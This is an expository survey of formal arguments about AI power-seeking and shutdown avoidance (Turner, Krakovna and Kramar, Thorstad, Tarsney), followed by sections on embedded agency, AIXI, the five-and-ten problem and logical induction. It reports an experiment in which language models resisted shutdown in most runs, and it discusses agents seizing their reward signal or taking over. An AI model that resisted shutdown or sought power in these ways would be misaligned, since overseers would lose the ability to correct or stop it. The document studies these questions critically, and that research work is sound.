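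In the discussion, he added that a log of this kind is unrealistic because, unlike a security camera, it goes on recording an agent's choices after the agent is destroyed. He also argued that equal POWER is the right answer for such a model, because the agent can never gain or lose influence over the state, and most reward functions favour no particular action.

The critic thought that complex physical environments could behave like the log. If a state specifies the position of every atom, it may preserve a trace of everything the agent has done. The critic imagined a sales chatbot in such a world, rewarded for the money a customer pays. The chatbot might still do best by manipulating the customer into taking over computers, so that nobody could interfere with the payments. Turner objected that one reward function doesn't establish a tendency across most reward functions. The critic wanted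 to give simple reward functions more weight, and Turner replied that the definition of POWER allows this because it works with any distribution over them.

By the end they agreed that POWER with independent rewards is the same everywhere in these models, but they still disagreed about whether this is a fault in the definition. Turner's reply convincingly answers the charge of arbitrariness, at least for a specific agent with a known encoding. It is less convincing as a defence of the match between POWER and everyday power, since nobody becomes more powerful because a log of their actions exists. If the rewards in the robot example ignore the log, POWER returns to 2/3 for on and 1/2 for off. But someone has to decide which features of a state the rewards should ignore, and the formula doesn't help with that decision.

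### Twenty definitions

The same critic reported spending more than 40 hours on successive versions of the paper, and counted about 19 non-trivial definitions, many of which build on earlier ones. The paper offered no simple description of the environments its main claim covered, so readers had to absorb all the definitions to find out. The critic advised people not to cite the paper as a formal proof of a core argument about AI risk.

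Turner disagreed with most of this. He pointed to the paper's caveats, including one that the results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. But he agreed that the paper should have stated its general principle about choices between separate sets of outcomes. Another reader thought the condition that some action leads to more long-run behaviours than another was intuitive enough.

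That summary leaves out the theorem's requirement of an exact match. If one of Pac-Man's ghosts moves at random, dying now leads to one particular screen with certainty, while a player who survives can't be sure of reaching any particular screen later. Swapping states can't turn a certain outcome into a mixture of outcomes, so the theorem doesn't apply, even though staying alive still seems to offer more options. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can make their condition hard to satisfy. On AXRP, Turner said he suspected that a slightly weaker conclusion would still hold after very small changes to an environment, but he had not proved it.

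Another disagreement concerned a robot in a room with a vase. The version of the paper the critic read suggested that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase, since breaking it removes options. The critic replied that for every reward function that favours an intact vase, swapping "intact" and "broken" gives one that favours a broken vase. Turner explained that he had meant that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase immediately, because a robot that leaves it alone can still break it later. A later version uses the phrase "immediately breaking the vase" and cites the same proposition.

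## From most reward functions to trained AI systems

The theorems in the previous section cover every way of rearranging a set of rewards among states. A developer chooses one reward function, and training then produces one system, which may not be optimal for that function. In 2021, Turner and colleagues wrote that they expected future work to extend the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

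### Retargetable decision-makers

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and gives each outcome a probability. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if, whenever a parameter makes it favour A, some rearrangement of that parameter makes it favour B. If n rearrangements do this and no two of them ever produce the same parameter, then in every orbit at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A.

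In the earlier example with shutdown and two other final states, a modeller can swap shutdown's reward with that of either other state, so n is 2. This matches the count of four cases where the agent stays on to two where it shuts down. The agent doesn't have to be optimal. One that always picks the worst final state also stays on in four of the six cases, and one that picks at random stays on two times in three, whatever the rewards are. An agent that shuts down regardless of its parameter is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

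The conclusion depends on what the parameter describes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts on a platform with five possible actions. Suppose every action except climbing down the ladder is fatal. If the parameter assigns a reward to each final screen, most parameters favour climbing down, because a surviving player can reach far more screens. If it assigns a reward to each first action and the agent takes the best one, four-fifths of the rearrangements of those rewards favour a fatal action. Turner and Tadepalli describe both cases, and consider retargetability over actions less worrying but less useful in practice. Anyone who applies the theorem to a real training process has to find out whether its parameters work like rewards for outcomes or rewards for actions.

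"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" argues that better training algorithms can be retargeted toward a wider range of final outcomes. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an older algorithm, DQN, explored too little to leave the first room, so rewards placed elsewhere couldn't affect what it learned. A stronger algorithm would learn to finish the game if someone moved the reward from the first screen to the last. The paper therefore speculates that sufficiently advanced training will, for most reward functions, produce agents that seek power. It also says that its results don't prove that people will build such agents, and that they are no cause for concern if the AI is aligned with human interests. "Most" still counts the reward functions that developers could have chosen.

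### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, instead count the goals an agent might learn from a single training run. They assume that the agent learns a goal that some reward function can represent, though not necessarily the one used in training. A reward function is training-compatible if it makes everything the agent did in training optimal. In the game CoinRun, the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin, which in training is always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both training-compatible. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

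In the theorem, the agent is in a new state, from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. One action shuts it down, and others lead to recurrent states, which the agent can revisit forever. The agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once, but it receives a recurrent state's reward on every visit.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent can enter a recurrent state at the next step and stay there. Its discounted visits to that state total 10, as for the robot in the first section. If the reward is 8 for shutdown and 0.5 for the recurrent state, shutdown is worth 8 and staying on is worth 5, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth 0.5 and staying on worth 80. With n such recurrent states there are n different swaps, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar assume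 that training is equally likely to produce any compatible reward function, which turns this fraction into a probability of at least 75% when there are three recurrent states.

They also assume that no reward is negative, and this matters. If the shutdown state and three recurrent states have rewards of −1, −2, −3 and −4 in some order, every order favours shutdown, because shutdown yields at least −4 and staying on yields at most −10.

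The proof needs a further assumption that the paper doesn't list. It treats any rearrangement of rewards among unvisited states as compatible with training because the agent never received those rewards. But whether an action was optimal also depends on the alternatives, and one of them may lead to an unvisited state. Suppose that in training the agent earned 5 per step by staying in a room, and that staying is worth 45 from the next step onwards. A door it never used leads to the new state in the example, which has no reward of its own. Before the swap, going through the door is worth about 6.5, so staying is optimal and the reward function is compatible. After the swap, going through the door is worth about 65, so the swapped function is not compatible and shouldn't be counted.

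The theorem holds if the agent can't reach the new states from any training state. That assumption is reasonable for CoinRun, where someone has to load a different level, but less so for an agent that can leave familiar situations by itself. Unlike most of the faults in earlier sections, this one is a missing step in a proof, so Lean's kernel would have rejected the proof.

### Whether all compatible goals are equally likely

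In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues that the equal-likelihood assumption ignores generalisation. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake and could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. In his view, the three bad options don't make a decent person less likely to walk away, because that person applies what they have learned from other animals and other people's property. Under the assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would have learned nothing about stealing albino snakes. Thorstad says this conflicts with what researchers know about current AI systems, which learn general features such as theft and respond to them in new situations.

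*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* makes a similar objection to a different argument, that AI systems will probably become schemers, which hide their real goals during training. It points out that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. Suppose a network learns the answers to 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to answer the other 100, and nearly all of them get only about half right. Yet trained networks often do much better, because training favours some functions over others.

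The theorem's result depends heavily on the assumption. Suppose training is w times as likely to produce a given reward function that favours shutdown as to produce each of its n swapped versions. The same counting argument then shows only that the probability of shutdown is at most w/(w + n). With three recurrent states, this limit is 25% if w is 1, but 90% if w is 27. CoinRun suggests that w can be far from 1, since when the coin moved, the agent generalised poorly but systematically, running to the end of the level rather than pursuing an arbitrary compatible goal.

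Krakovna and Kramar can fairly reply that they called the random choice a simplifying assumption and asked for research on how likely it is to hold. Rejecting the assumption doesn't show that agents will accept shutdown, because training could favour the wrong goals as easily as the right ones. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests, but says the theorem provides no evidence of this.

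Experiments can test trained systems directly. Thorstad describes one by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), in which thirteen language models solved a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned them that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Researchers at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. None of these tasks involved serious harm, so they provide little evidence about catastrophes. But the models had the same options in every condition, so the number of options can't explain why the instructions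 made such a difference.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

Three claims about power are progressively stronger: that it is useful for many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for existential risk needs the third claim, while defenders of that case mostly support the first. He gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

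The bank example works better against informal arguments than against the theorems. A reward function represents everything the agent cares about, including its scruples, so if the function favours robbery, those scruples have already been counted. Thorstad argues that permutations don't show whether such reward functions are typical of real agents. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who prefers robbery, and adding blackmail and murder to the list gives many more such people. None of this makes it likely that he could easily have become one of them. Drawing a conclusion about a particular AI would require showing that slightly different training could have given it the permuted values.

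Showing that an agent would avoid shutdown also does not show that it would take over. In the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues conjectured that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they made no claims about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) likewise argues separately that many goals encourage power-seeking, that training would reinforce such goals, and that misaligned systems could gain control of key levers of power.

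The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also doubts the step to taking over. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering humans could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow concludes that showing that AI agents will seek power in a troubling sense requires more substantial assumptions about what they want.

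Another of Thorstad's objections is similar to the example of shutdown states with serial numbers. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If the network is large enough, most reward functions favour entering it, so developers could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike, counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do.

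The best reply accepts that the states are much alike and counts only differences that an agent's goals could plausibly be about, such as the number of paperclips. Counting this way would still favour staying outside. But someone has to decide which differences matter, as with the log of the robot's actions in the previous section, and the permutations were supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

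### Random agents without reward functions

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to keep what is right in the idea of instrumental convergence while assuming less about agents and their environments. He is responding to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier paper *What power seeking theorems do not show*. His agents move through a finite decision tree of choices and chance events until they reach one of at least three outcomes. They maximise expected utility, but the utility function applies only to final outcomes and doesn't have to be a sum of rewards over time.

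Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution is symmetric, so swapping the utilities of any outcomes gives an equally likely function. It is regular, meaning it gives some probability to every region of possible utility functions. It also gives zero probability to functions that assign every outcome the same utility. He calls an agent whose utility function is drawn this way a random agent.

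Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries over outcomes. "Wider" can mean several things, and each has different consequences for a random agent choosing between options X and Y:

| Relation | X gives more power than Y if | A random agent chooses X |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y does, and others | More often than Y |
| Interiority | X extends Y's range of lotteries in every direction | With probability 1 |
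| Permuted inclusion | X offers a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries, and others | At least as often as Y |
| Permuted interiority | X extends a relabelled copy of Y's range in every direction | More often than Y |

These results hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. Tarsney calls power weakly convergent if a random agent chooses it at least as often as the alternative, strictly convergent if the agent chooses it more often, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

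Permuted inclusion gives only the weak result because it allows outcomes to be relabelled. Suppose Y offers a single lottery, which gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while X offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns Y's lottery into one of X's, so X gives more power. But an agent chooses Y if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and X if it prefers outcome 2, and the two preferences are equally likely.

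One example in Tarsney's appendix doesn't meet his definition of interiority. To show that permuted interiority is not absolutely convergent, he compares a choice between two certain outcomes with an even lottery over two others. But with four outcomes, mixtures of only two can't be varied in every direction. The mismatch is small, and a different example shows that the claim is still true. Suppose Y gives three outcomes probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, and X offers a small range of lotteries surrounding 20%, 60% and 20%. An agent that wants only the first outcome chooses Y.

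Gallow had warned that such results can be trivial. As Tarsney quotes him, if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without costs, its usefulness follows from the definition. Tarsney concedes that his first two results are elementary, but says they also imply that an agent will accept some risk to gain power in the interiority sense. With some idealisation, they also cover survival, because a destroyed agent can affect nothing and so has only one lottery available, which a surviving agent could also get by doing nothing.

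### Options that power cannot rank

Real options usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of decision trees is even weakly convergent. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets the agent raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. If the agent assigns utility 0 to one outcome and 1 to all the others, the first option has an expected utility of 1 and the second 11/12. If it assigns 1 to one outcome and 0 to all the others, the first has an expected utility of 1/9 and the second 1/4.

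A symmetric distribution over reward functions can make a random agent almost certain to be easy to please or almost certain to be hard to please. So we can't tell which option the agent is more likely to choose without knowing which kind of agent the distribution favors. POWER ranks any two states once someone has chosen a distribution, but for options like these the ranking depends on that choice.

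The problem matters less for absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can be worth more to an agent that maximises expected utility. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good, because small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly. Suppose an attempt to gain absolute power leads to the agent's best outcome, worth 1, if it succeeds and its worst, worth 0, if it fails. An agent that otherwise expects 0.3 will try unless the chance of failure is above 70%, but one that already expects 0.95 will not accept a chance above 5%. Convergence therefore predicts more about systems with a good chance of near-absolute power than about systems in a world where many others can resist them.

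Even absolute power in this sense need not be power over anyone. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who would all accept whatever toppings any of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the order, and nobody has been disempowered. Seeking power requires disempowering others only when they want different things and will not give way. Tarsney also says he has given no reason to think that the goals of real AI systems are randomly generated. His theorems are more general than those about reward functions, but anyone who applies them to trained systems has to defend much the same assumption that Thorstad rejects.

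### How Turner and others use the theorems

Turner is now one of the sharper critics of this use of his work. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal account of the theorems, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

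The 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward in training strengthens whatever computations led to it, which doesn't necessarily make the agent want reward. Suppose an AI would get reward for pressing a button it has never pressed. Pressing it would strengthen the tendency to press it again, but the AI has no reason to want that unless training has already reinforced thoughts about getting reward. A theorem about agents that maximise a reward function therefore doesn't directly describe agents trained with that function.

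Turner was more hopeful about the 2022 paper, which he thought might apply to realistic training and was better suited to explaining the risk to other researchers. He has since grouped both papers with the counting arguments he considers irrelevant to what training produces, and says he misdirected thousands of hours to proving such theorems. Another researcher had told him years earlier that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study. Turner disagreed, but later wrote that ignoring this advice was a serious error. He has not withdrawn the proofs, and still thinks they show something interesting about agents that plan towards their own goals.

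Other researchers don't always keep the qualifications when they cite the theorems. In the introduction to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad cites the 2021 paper for the reply that shutting down artificial agents may be harder than it appears, without mentioning "most reward functions" or optimal policies. He is reporting other people's argument, and he restores the quantifier when he examines Krakovna and Kramar's theorem. Tarsney keeps the quantifier, noting that Turner and colleagues use permutations to express what is true for "most" final goals, and lists their assumption of discounted rewards as a limitation. Turner and Tadepalli's abstract says that most reward functions have an optimal policy that seeks power, but a later passage drops the quantifier and says that optimal policies have self-preservation tendencies.

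## Optimality, counterfactuals and logical uncertainty for embedded agents

Almost all the agents in the previous sections stand outside the world they act on. An MDP lists what each action leads to, but it contains no description of the machine that chooses the action. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare this to a person, Alexei, playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head and never has to think about his own brain, because his brain isn't part of the game.

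A robot in the physical world is an embedded agent, made of the same kind of parts as its surroundings. It is smaller than its world, so it can't store an exact model of it. The world can damage or change the robot, and the robot can change itself. Several standard definitions fail for such an agent. The optimal action is normally the one with the best outcome, but an embedded agent takes only one action, and which one it takes is a fact about its world. Bayesian learning starts from a list of possible worlds that includes the true one, but no such list fits inside the agent. Probability theory also assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

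MIRI researchers turned these gaps into a research agenda. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that testing alone can't justify confidence in a very capable system, and that people also need an exact statement of the problem the system is meant to solve. It compares this to chess, where nobody could judge a practical shortcut without first having a definition of checkmate and the idea of a tree of possible moves.

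### AIXI and universal intelligence

Such a statement exists for agents like Alexei. In 2000, Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an agent that assumes only that some program generates its observations and rewards. At each step, AIXI considers every program that fits what it has seen so far, giving a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest weighted average future reward.

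Suppose only two programs fit AIXI's observations, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so AIXI gives the shorter program a probability of 80%. Moving left earns 0.5 if the shorter program is right and nothing otherwise. Moving right earns 1 if the longer program is right and nothing otherwise. The expected reward is 0.4 for left and 0.2 for right, so AIXI moves left. No computer can run AIXI in full, because checking every program would require solving problems that no program can solve.

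Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, used the same weights to measure intelligence, which they describe informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy and the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Simpler environments therefore get more weight, which is meant to reward agents for preferring simple explanations.

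Legg and Hutter defend this preference with a story about a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. You keep the note whenever you answer yes. By the thirteenth note, yes is the intelligent answer, even if the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one.

Legg and Hutter also checked their formula against clear cases. An agent that acts at random scores low, as does the chess computer Deep Blue, which can only play chess. A simple program that records which actions have led to reward scores higher than Deep Blue, and AIXI scores highest of all. AIXI's top score is weak evidence for the measure, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), also calls the score unsurprising.

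### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter had also proved in 2002 that AIXI, an agent that faces every computable environment, is Pareto optimal. A policy is Pareto optimal in a set of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal. Suppose that some rival to a policy of doing nothing does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. At some point, the rival must act where the idle policy would not. Some environment reproduces the events up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 at every later step if the agent did nothing at that moment and 0 if it acted. The idle policy does better than the rival in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any other policy, even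 an uncomputable one, because the environment only has to store one finite history and one action.

Hutter's 2002 theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal is still true, and Lean's kernel would accept a correct proof of it. But the theorem no longer counts in AIXI's favour, since doing nothing is Pareto optimal too. This flaw is harder to see than the one in Nayebi's first definition of a functional off switch, where a careful reader could notice that cutting the wires makes no difference. It took a second theorem to show that the definition of Pareto optimality excludes no policy. Restricting the set of environments doesn't easily fix this, because the environment used in the second theorem's proof is already very simple.

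### The choice of universal machine

Legg and Hutter's measure distinguishes between agents, but its scores depend on an arbitrary choice of universal machine, a machine that can run any program. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, much as the length of a text depends on its language. Any universal machine can imitate any other with the help of a translator, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to K. Legg and Hutter expected this length to be small for reasonable machines.

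That is reassuring for prediction, where a different machine adds only a limited number of errors, but less so for an agent, which may never recover from an early mistake. Adding a constant to K also multiplies the weights, so a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

Leike and Hutter exploit this with what they call a dogmatic prior. They pick any computable policy and a small number ε, and choose the weights so that AIXI assigns a high probability to a trap environment. This environment looks normal as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but any deviation means zero reward forever. If ε is 0.1, AIXI gives the trap a probability of about 91%, so it expects at most 0.09 from deviating. It follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. It never learns that there is no trap, because the trap environment makes the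 same predictions as AIXI's other hypotheses until the agent deviates.

If the task is to predict a sequence of bits and the chosen policy gets only every third bit right, AIXI scores 1/3, which is worse than tossing a coin.

The same construction undermines the measure of intelligence. Whichever machine defines the scores, Leike and Hutter can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum by building AIXI on a different machine. They can also bring the score of any computable policy, including doing nothing, arbitrarily close to the maximum by changing the machine that defines the scores.

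One can object that these machines are unnatural, and Leike and Hutter agree, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to require short translators between the chosen machine and a standard one. With ε at 0.1, programs for the standard machine need only 4 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. Translating in the other direction takes more bits, though it takes the fewest for simple policies such as doing nothing. The proposal also requires someone to choose the standard machine. Markus Müller had earlier tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the stable weighting he was looking for does not exist.

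Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no remaining optimality property that is both non-trivial and independent of the choice of universal Turing machine. The underlying problem is that AIXI explores too little to correct its initial biases. BayesExp adds exploration, and its average shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero in every computable environment. This property is non-trivial, since most policies lack it, but it is a poor account of good behaviour. An agent can satisfy it by entering an inescapable trap where rewards are low and the best policy is easy to find, because it then does as well as any agent could from there. BayesExp also has to try actions that it knows are very likely to be disastrous.

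Other objections would remain even if everyone agreed on a machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and success in decisions, but rejects the appeal to simplicity that produces the weights. Soares and Fallenstein call the measure insightful, but point out that it scores only the rewards an agent observes, so an agent that seized control of its own reward signal would score very well. They would rather score what happens in the world, for instance by how much diamond it contains after the agent acts. But the agent's model of the world may be a program that doesn't mention atoms, and no one knows in general how to find the diamond in it.

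### The five-and-ten problem

An agent has to compare what would happen under each of its possible actions. For an embedded agent that can reason about its own code, it isn't clear what "would happen" means for the actions it doesn't take. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that wants as much money as possible and chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note, keeping the one it takes.

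Their agent knows its own program and the program of its world. It spends a long time searching for a proof of a sentence of this form, with x greater than y:

If I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y.

If the agent finds a proof that seems to show the 5 is better, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the 5, even though this rule looks sensible.

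The reason is Löb's theorem, which concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. If the system can prove that a sentence S would be true if it were provable, then it can prove S. Let S be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose S is provable. The agent finds a proof, and because 5 is more than 0, it takes the 5.
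2. The first half of S is then true, because the agent gets 5. The second half is true as well, because in formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true, and the agent does not take the 10.
3. The system can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so it proves that S is true if S is provable.
4. By Löb's theorem, S is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Every step is correct, and the agent believes nothing false. "If I take the 10, I get 10" and "if I take the 10, I get 0" are both true, for the same reason. The mistake is to treat a provable "if" statement as an account of what would have happened. In ordinary English, we would say that someone who left a $10 note on the table would have got $10 by taking it, and the formal "if" does not express this.

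Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making the 10 the agent's default choice. A fairer agent would search for any proof about the consequences of both actions, shortest first, and take whichever action the proof shows to be better. In this simple world, it finds the sensible proof and takes the 10. But if the world's program is rewritten to do the same thing in a way that is harder to analyse, the sensible proof becomes longer while the misleading proof barely changes in length, and the agent takes the 5 again.

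Probabilities don't solve the problem. The expected value of taking the 10 depends on P(I get 10 | I take the 10), and if the agent is certain that it won't take the 10, this is 0 divided by 0. With a little uncertainty, the probability is defined but may still be unreasonable. Suppose the agent thinks it would take the 10 only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and that a damaged agent would lose the money nine times out of ten. Taking the 10 then has an expected value of $1, so the agent takes the 5.

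Another approach is to make the agent occasionally try each action, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns from experience what the 10 is worth. But an action taken rarely and unpredictably can have different effects from the same action taken consistently. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer can't foresee it, but the interviewer would not hire an applicant who planned to steal.

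People find the five-and-ten problem easy because they look at it from outside, where they can swap one agent for another and compare the results. An embedded agent can't observe how its world would respond to a different agent. Demski and Garrabrant consider that there may be no correct counterfactuals, only ones that agents invent, but they argue that we would still need to explain why people reliably take the $10.

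Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent follows the policy it would have committed to before it learned anything. Suppose Alice receives a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states a probability p that it is high. She loses p² dollars. If she has a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 half the time, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents each time. An updateless Alice chooses between these policies as if the cards had not yet been dealt, so she keeps even a low card hidden. The theory works well in such examples, but it requires the agent's earlier self to have foreseen every possibility, which an embedded agent can't do.

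Löb's theorem also causes trouble for an agent that wants to trust its future self or a successor by accepting in advance anything they prove. The agent would have to accept "if S is provable, then S" for every sentence S, and by Löb's theorem it could then prove every S, including false ones. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in the same way once they contain self-referential sentences, and proposes two replacements. An agent that trusts its successor without any such reasoning may put a task off forever because it always expects to do it later, as Demski and Garrabrant describe.

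### Prices for unproved mathematics

An embedded agent will often have to act before it can work out everything that follows from what it knows, so it will be uncertain about some of those consequences. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does, so the laws of probability require an agent to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

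*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces these laws with a weaker requirement. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.3 is a price of 30 cents. Every day, the reasoner announces new prices and a theorem prover publishes more theorems. Traders are programs that choose what to buy and sell. They must be efficient, meaning that their running time on day n is at most some polynomial in n.

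A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. "Possible" here means consistent, as far as basic logic goes, with the theorems published so far. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a reasoner that meets it is called a logical inductor. For example, if a sentence costs 30 cents and its negation 40 cents, a trader can buy both for 70 cents and is sure to receive $1. A logical inductor can set prices like these occasionally, but not forever.

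Garrabrant and colleagues prove many properties from this one criterion, usually by describing a trader that would get rich if the property failed:

| Property | What the prices do | How a trader would profit otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | The price of each sentence settles down. | Buy whenever the price is low and sell whenever it is high. |
| Coherence in the limit | The final prices obey the laws of probability. | Trade bundles of related sentences whose prices don't add up. |
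| Provability induction | If an efficient program lists only theorems, the price of the nth on day n approaches 1. | Buy the theorems cheaply and wait for the proofs. |
| Learning frequencies | "The nth digit of π is a 7" gets a price near 0.1 for large n, if no efficient method predicts the digits. | Buy or sell many such sentences at the wrong price. |
| Non-dogmatism | A sentence that the theory can neither prove nor disprove ends up strictly between 0 and 1. | If the price falls towards 0, buy one share at 1/2, another at 1/4, another at 1/8 and so on, for at most $1 in all. |

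Provability induction means that the reasoner can recognise a pattern long before it sees the proofs. *Logical Induction* compares this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

The criterion also handles self-reference. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.5". It is true when its price is below 0.5, so traders should buy it then and sell it at higher prices. Its price converges to 0.5. A trader's orders must change continuously with the price, so there is always a price at which the orders balance. Logical inductors also come to trust their own later beliefs, in an approximate sense that avoids the contradiction from Löb's theorem.

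Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. It combines all efficient traders, each with a budget, into one firm. Every day it sets prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing.

The evidence that this definition fits good reasoning is better than for most definitions in this field. Philosophers and mathematicians had proposed many of the requirements decades earlier, so they weren't invented to suit the criterion. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), the shorter version of the paper, lists twelve. The criterion was designed to meet only two of them, that a computer can produce the probabilities and that efficient traders can't exploit them, and the other ten followed. Unlike Pareto optimality, the criterion also isn't empty. A reasoner that always prices every sentence at 50 cents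 fails it, because a trader can keep buying obvious theorems at half their value.

### What a logical inductor may believe today

The criterion's main weakness is that it constrains beliefs only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. Their example is ruining its beliefs on day 23 by setting every price to 0. A reasoner could therefore have nonsensical beliefs for the first trillion days and still meet the definition, so the criterion alone guarantees nothing about a machine that runs for a limited time.

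No program can calculate in general how long a provable sentence's price will take to approach 1. Suppose a program could compute, for any provable sentence and any level below 1, a deadline after which the sentence's price stays above that level. It could then decide whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking for a price that is too low after a deadline. The program would always find one or the other, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below 1. But no program can decide provability for theories that can describe computation.

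"Logical Induction" acknowledges these limits, describing its algorithm as impractical and its criterion as capturing "a portion" of good reasoning. The paper compares its approach to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, on which AIXI is based. Solomonoff's theory is uncomputable, but it has inspired practical methods that combine the advice of many predictors.

A logical inductor also can't decide which questions to think about, and it may not give sensible answers about impossible situations. In 1993, a mathematician who was asked what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false would have talked about elliptic curves. Now that the theorem has been proved, its negation formally implies everything, including 1 = 2, yet the earlier answer still seems better. An agent in the five-and-ten problem needs the earlier kind of answer about the action it can prove it won't take. Garrabrant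 and colleagues left this problem open.

### Putting AIXI inside its world

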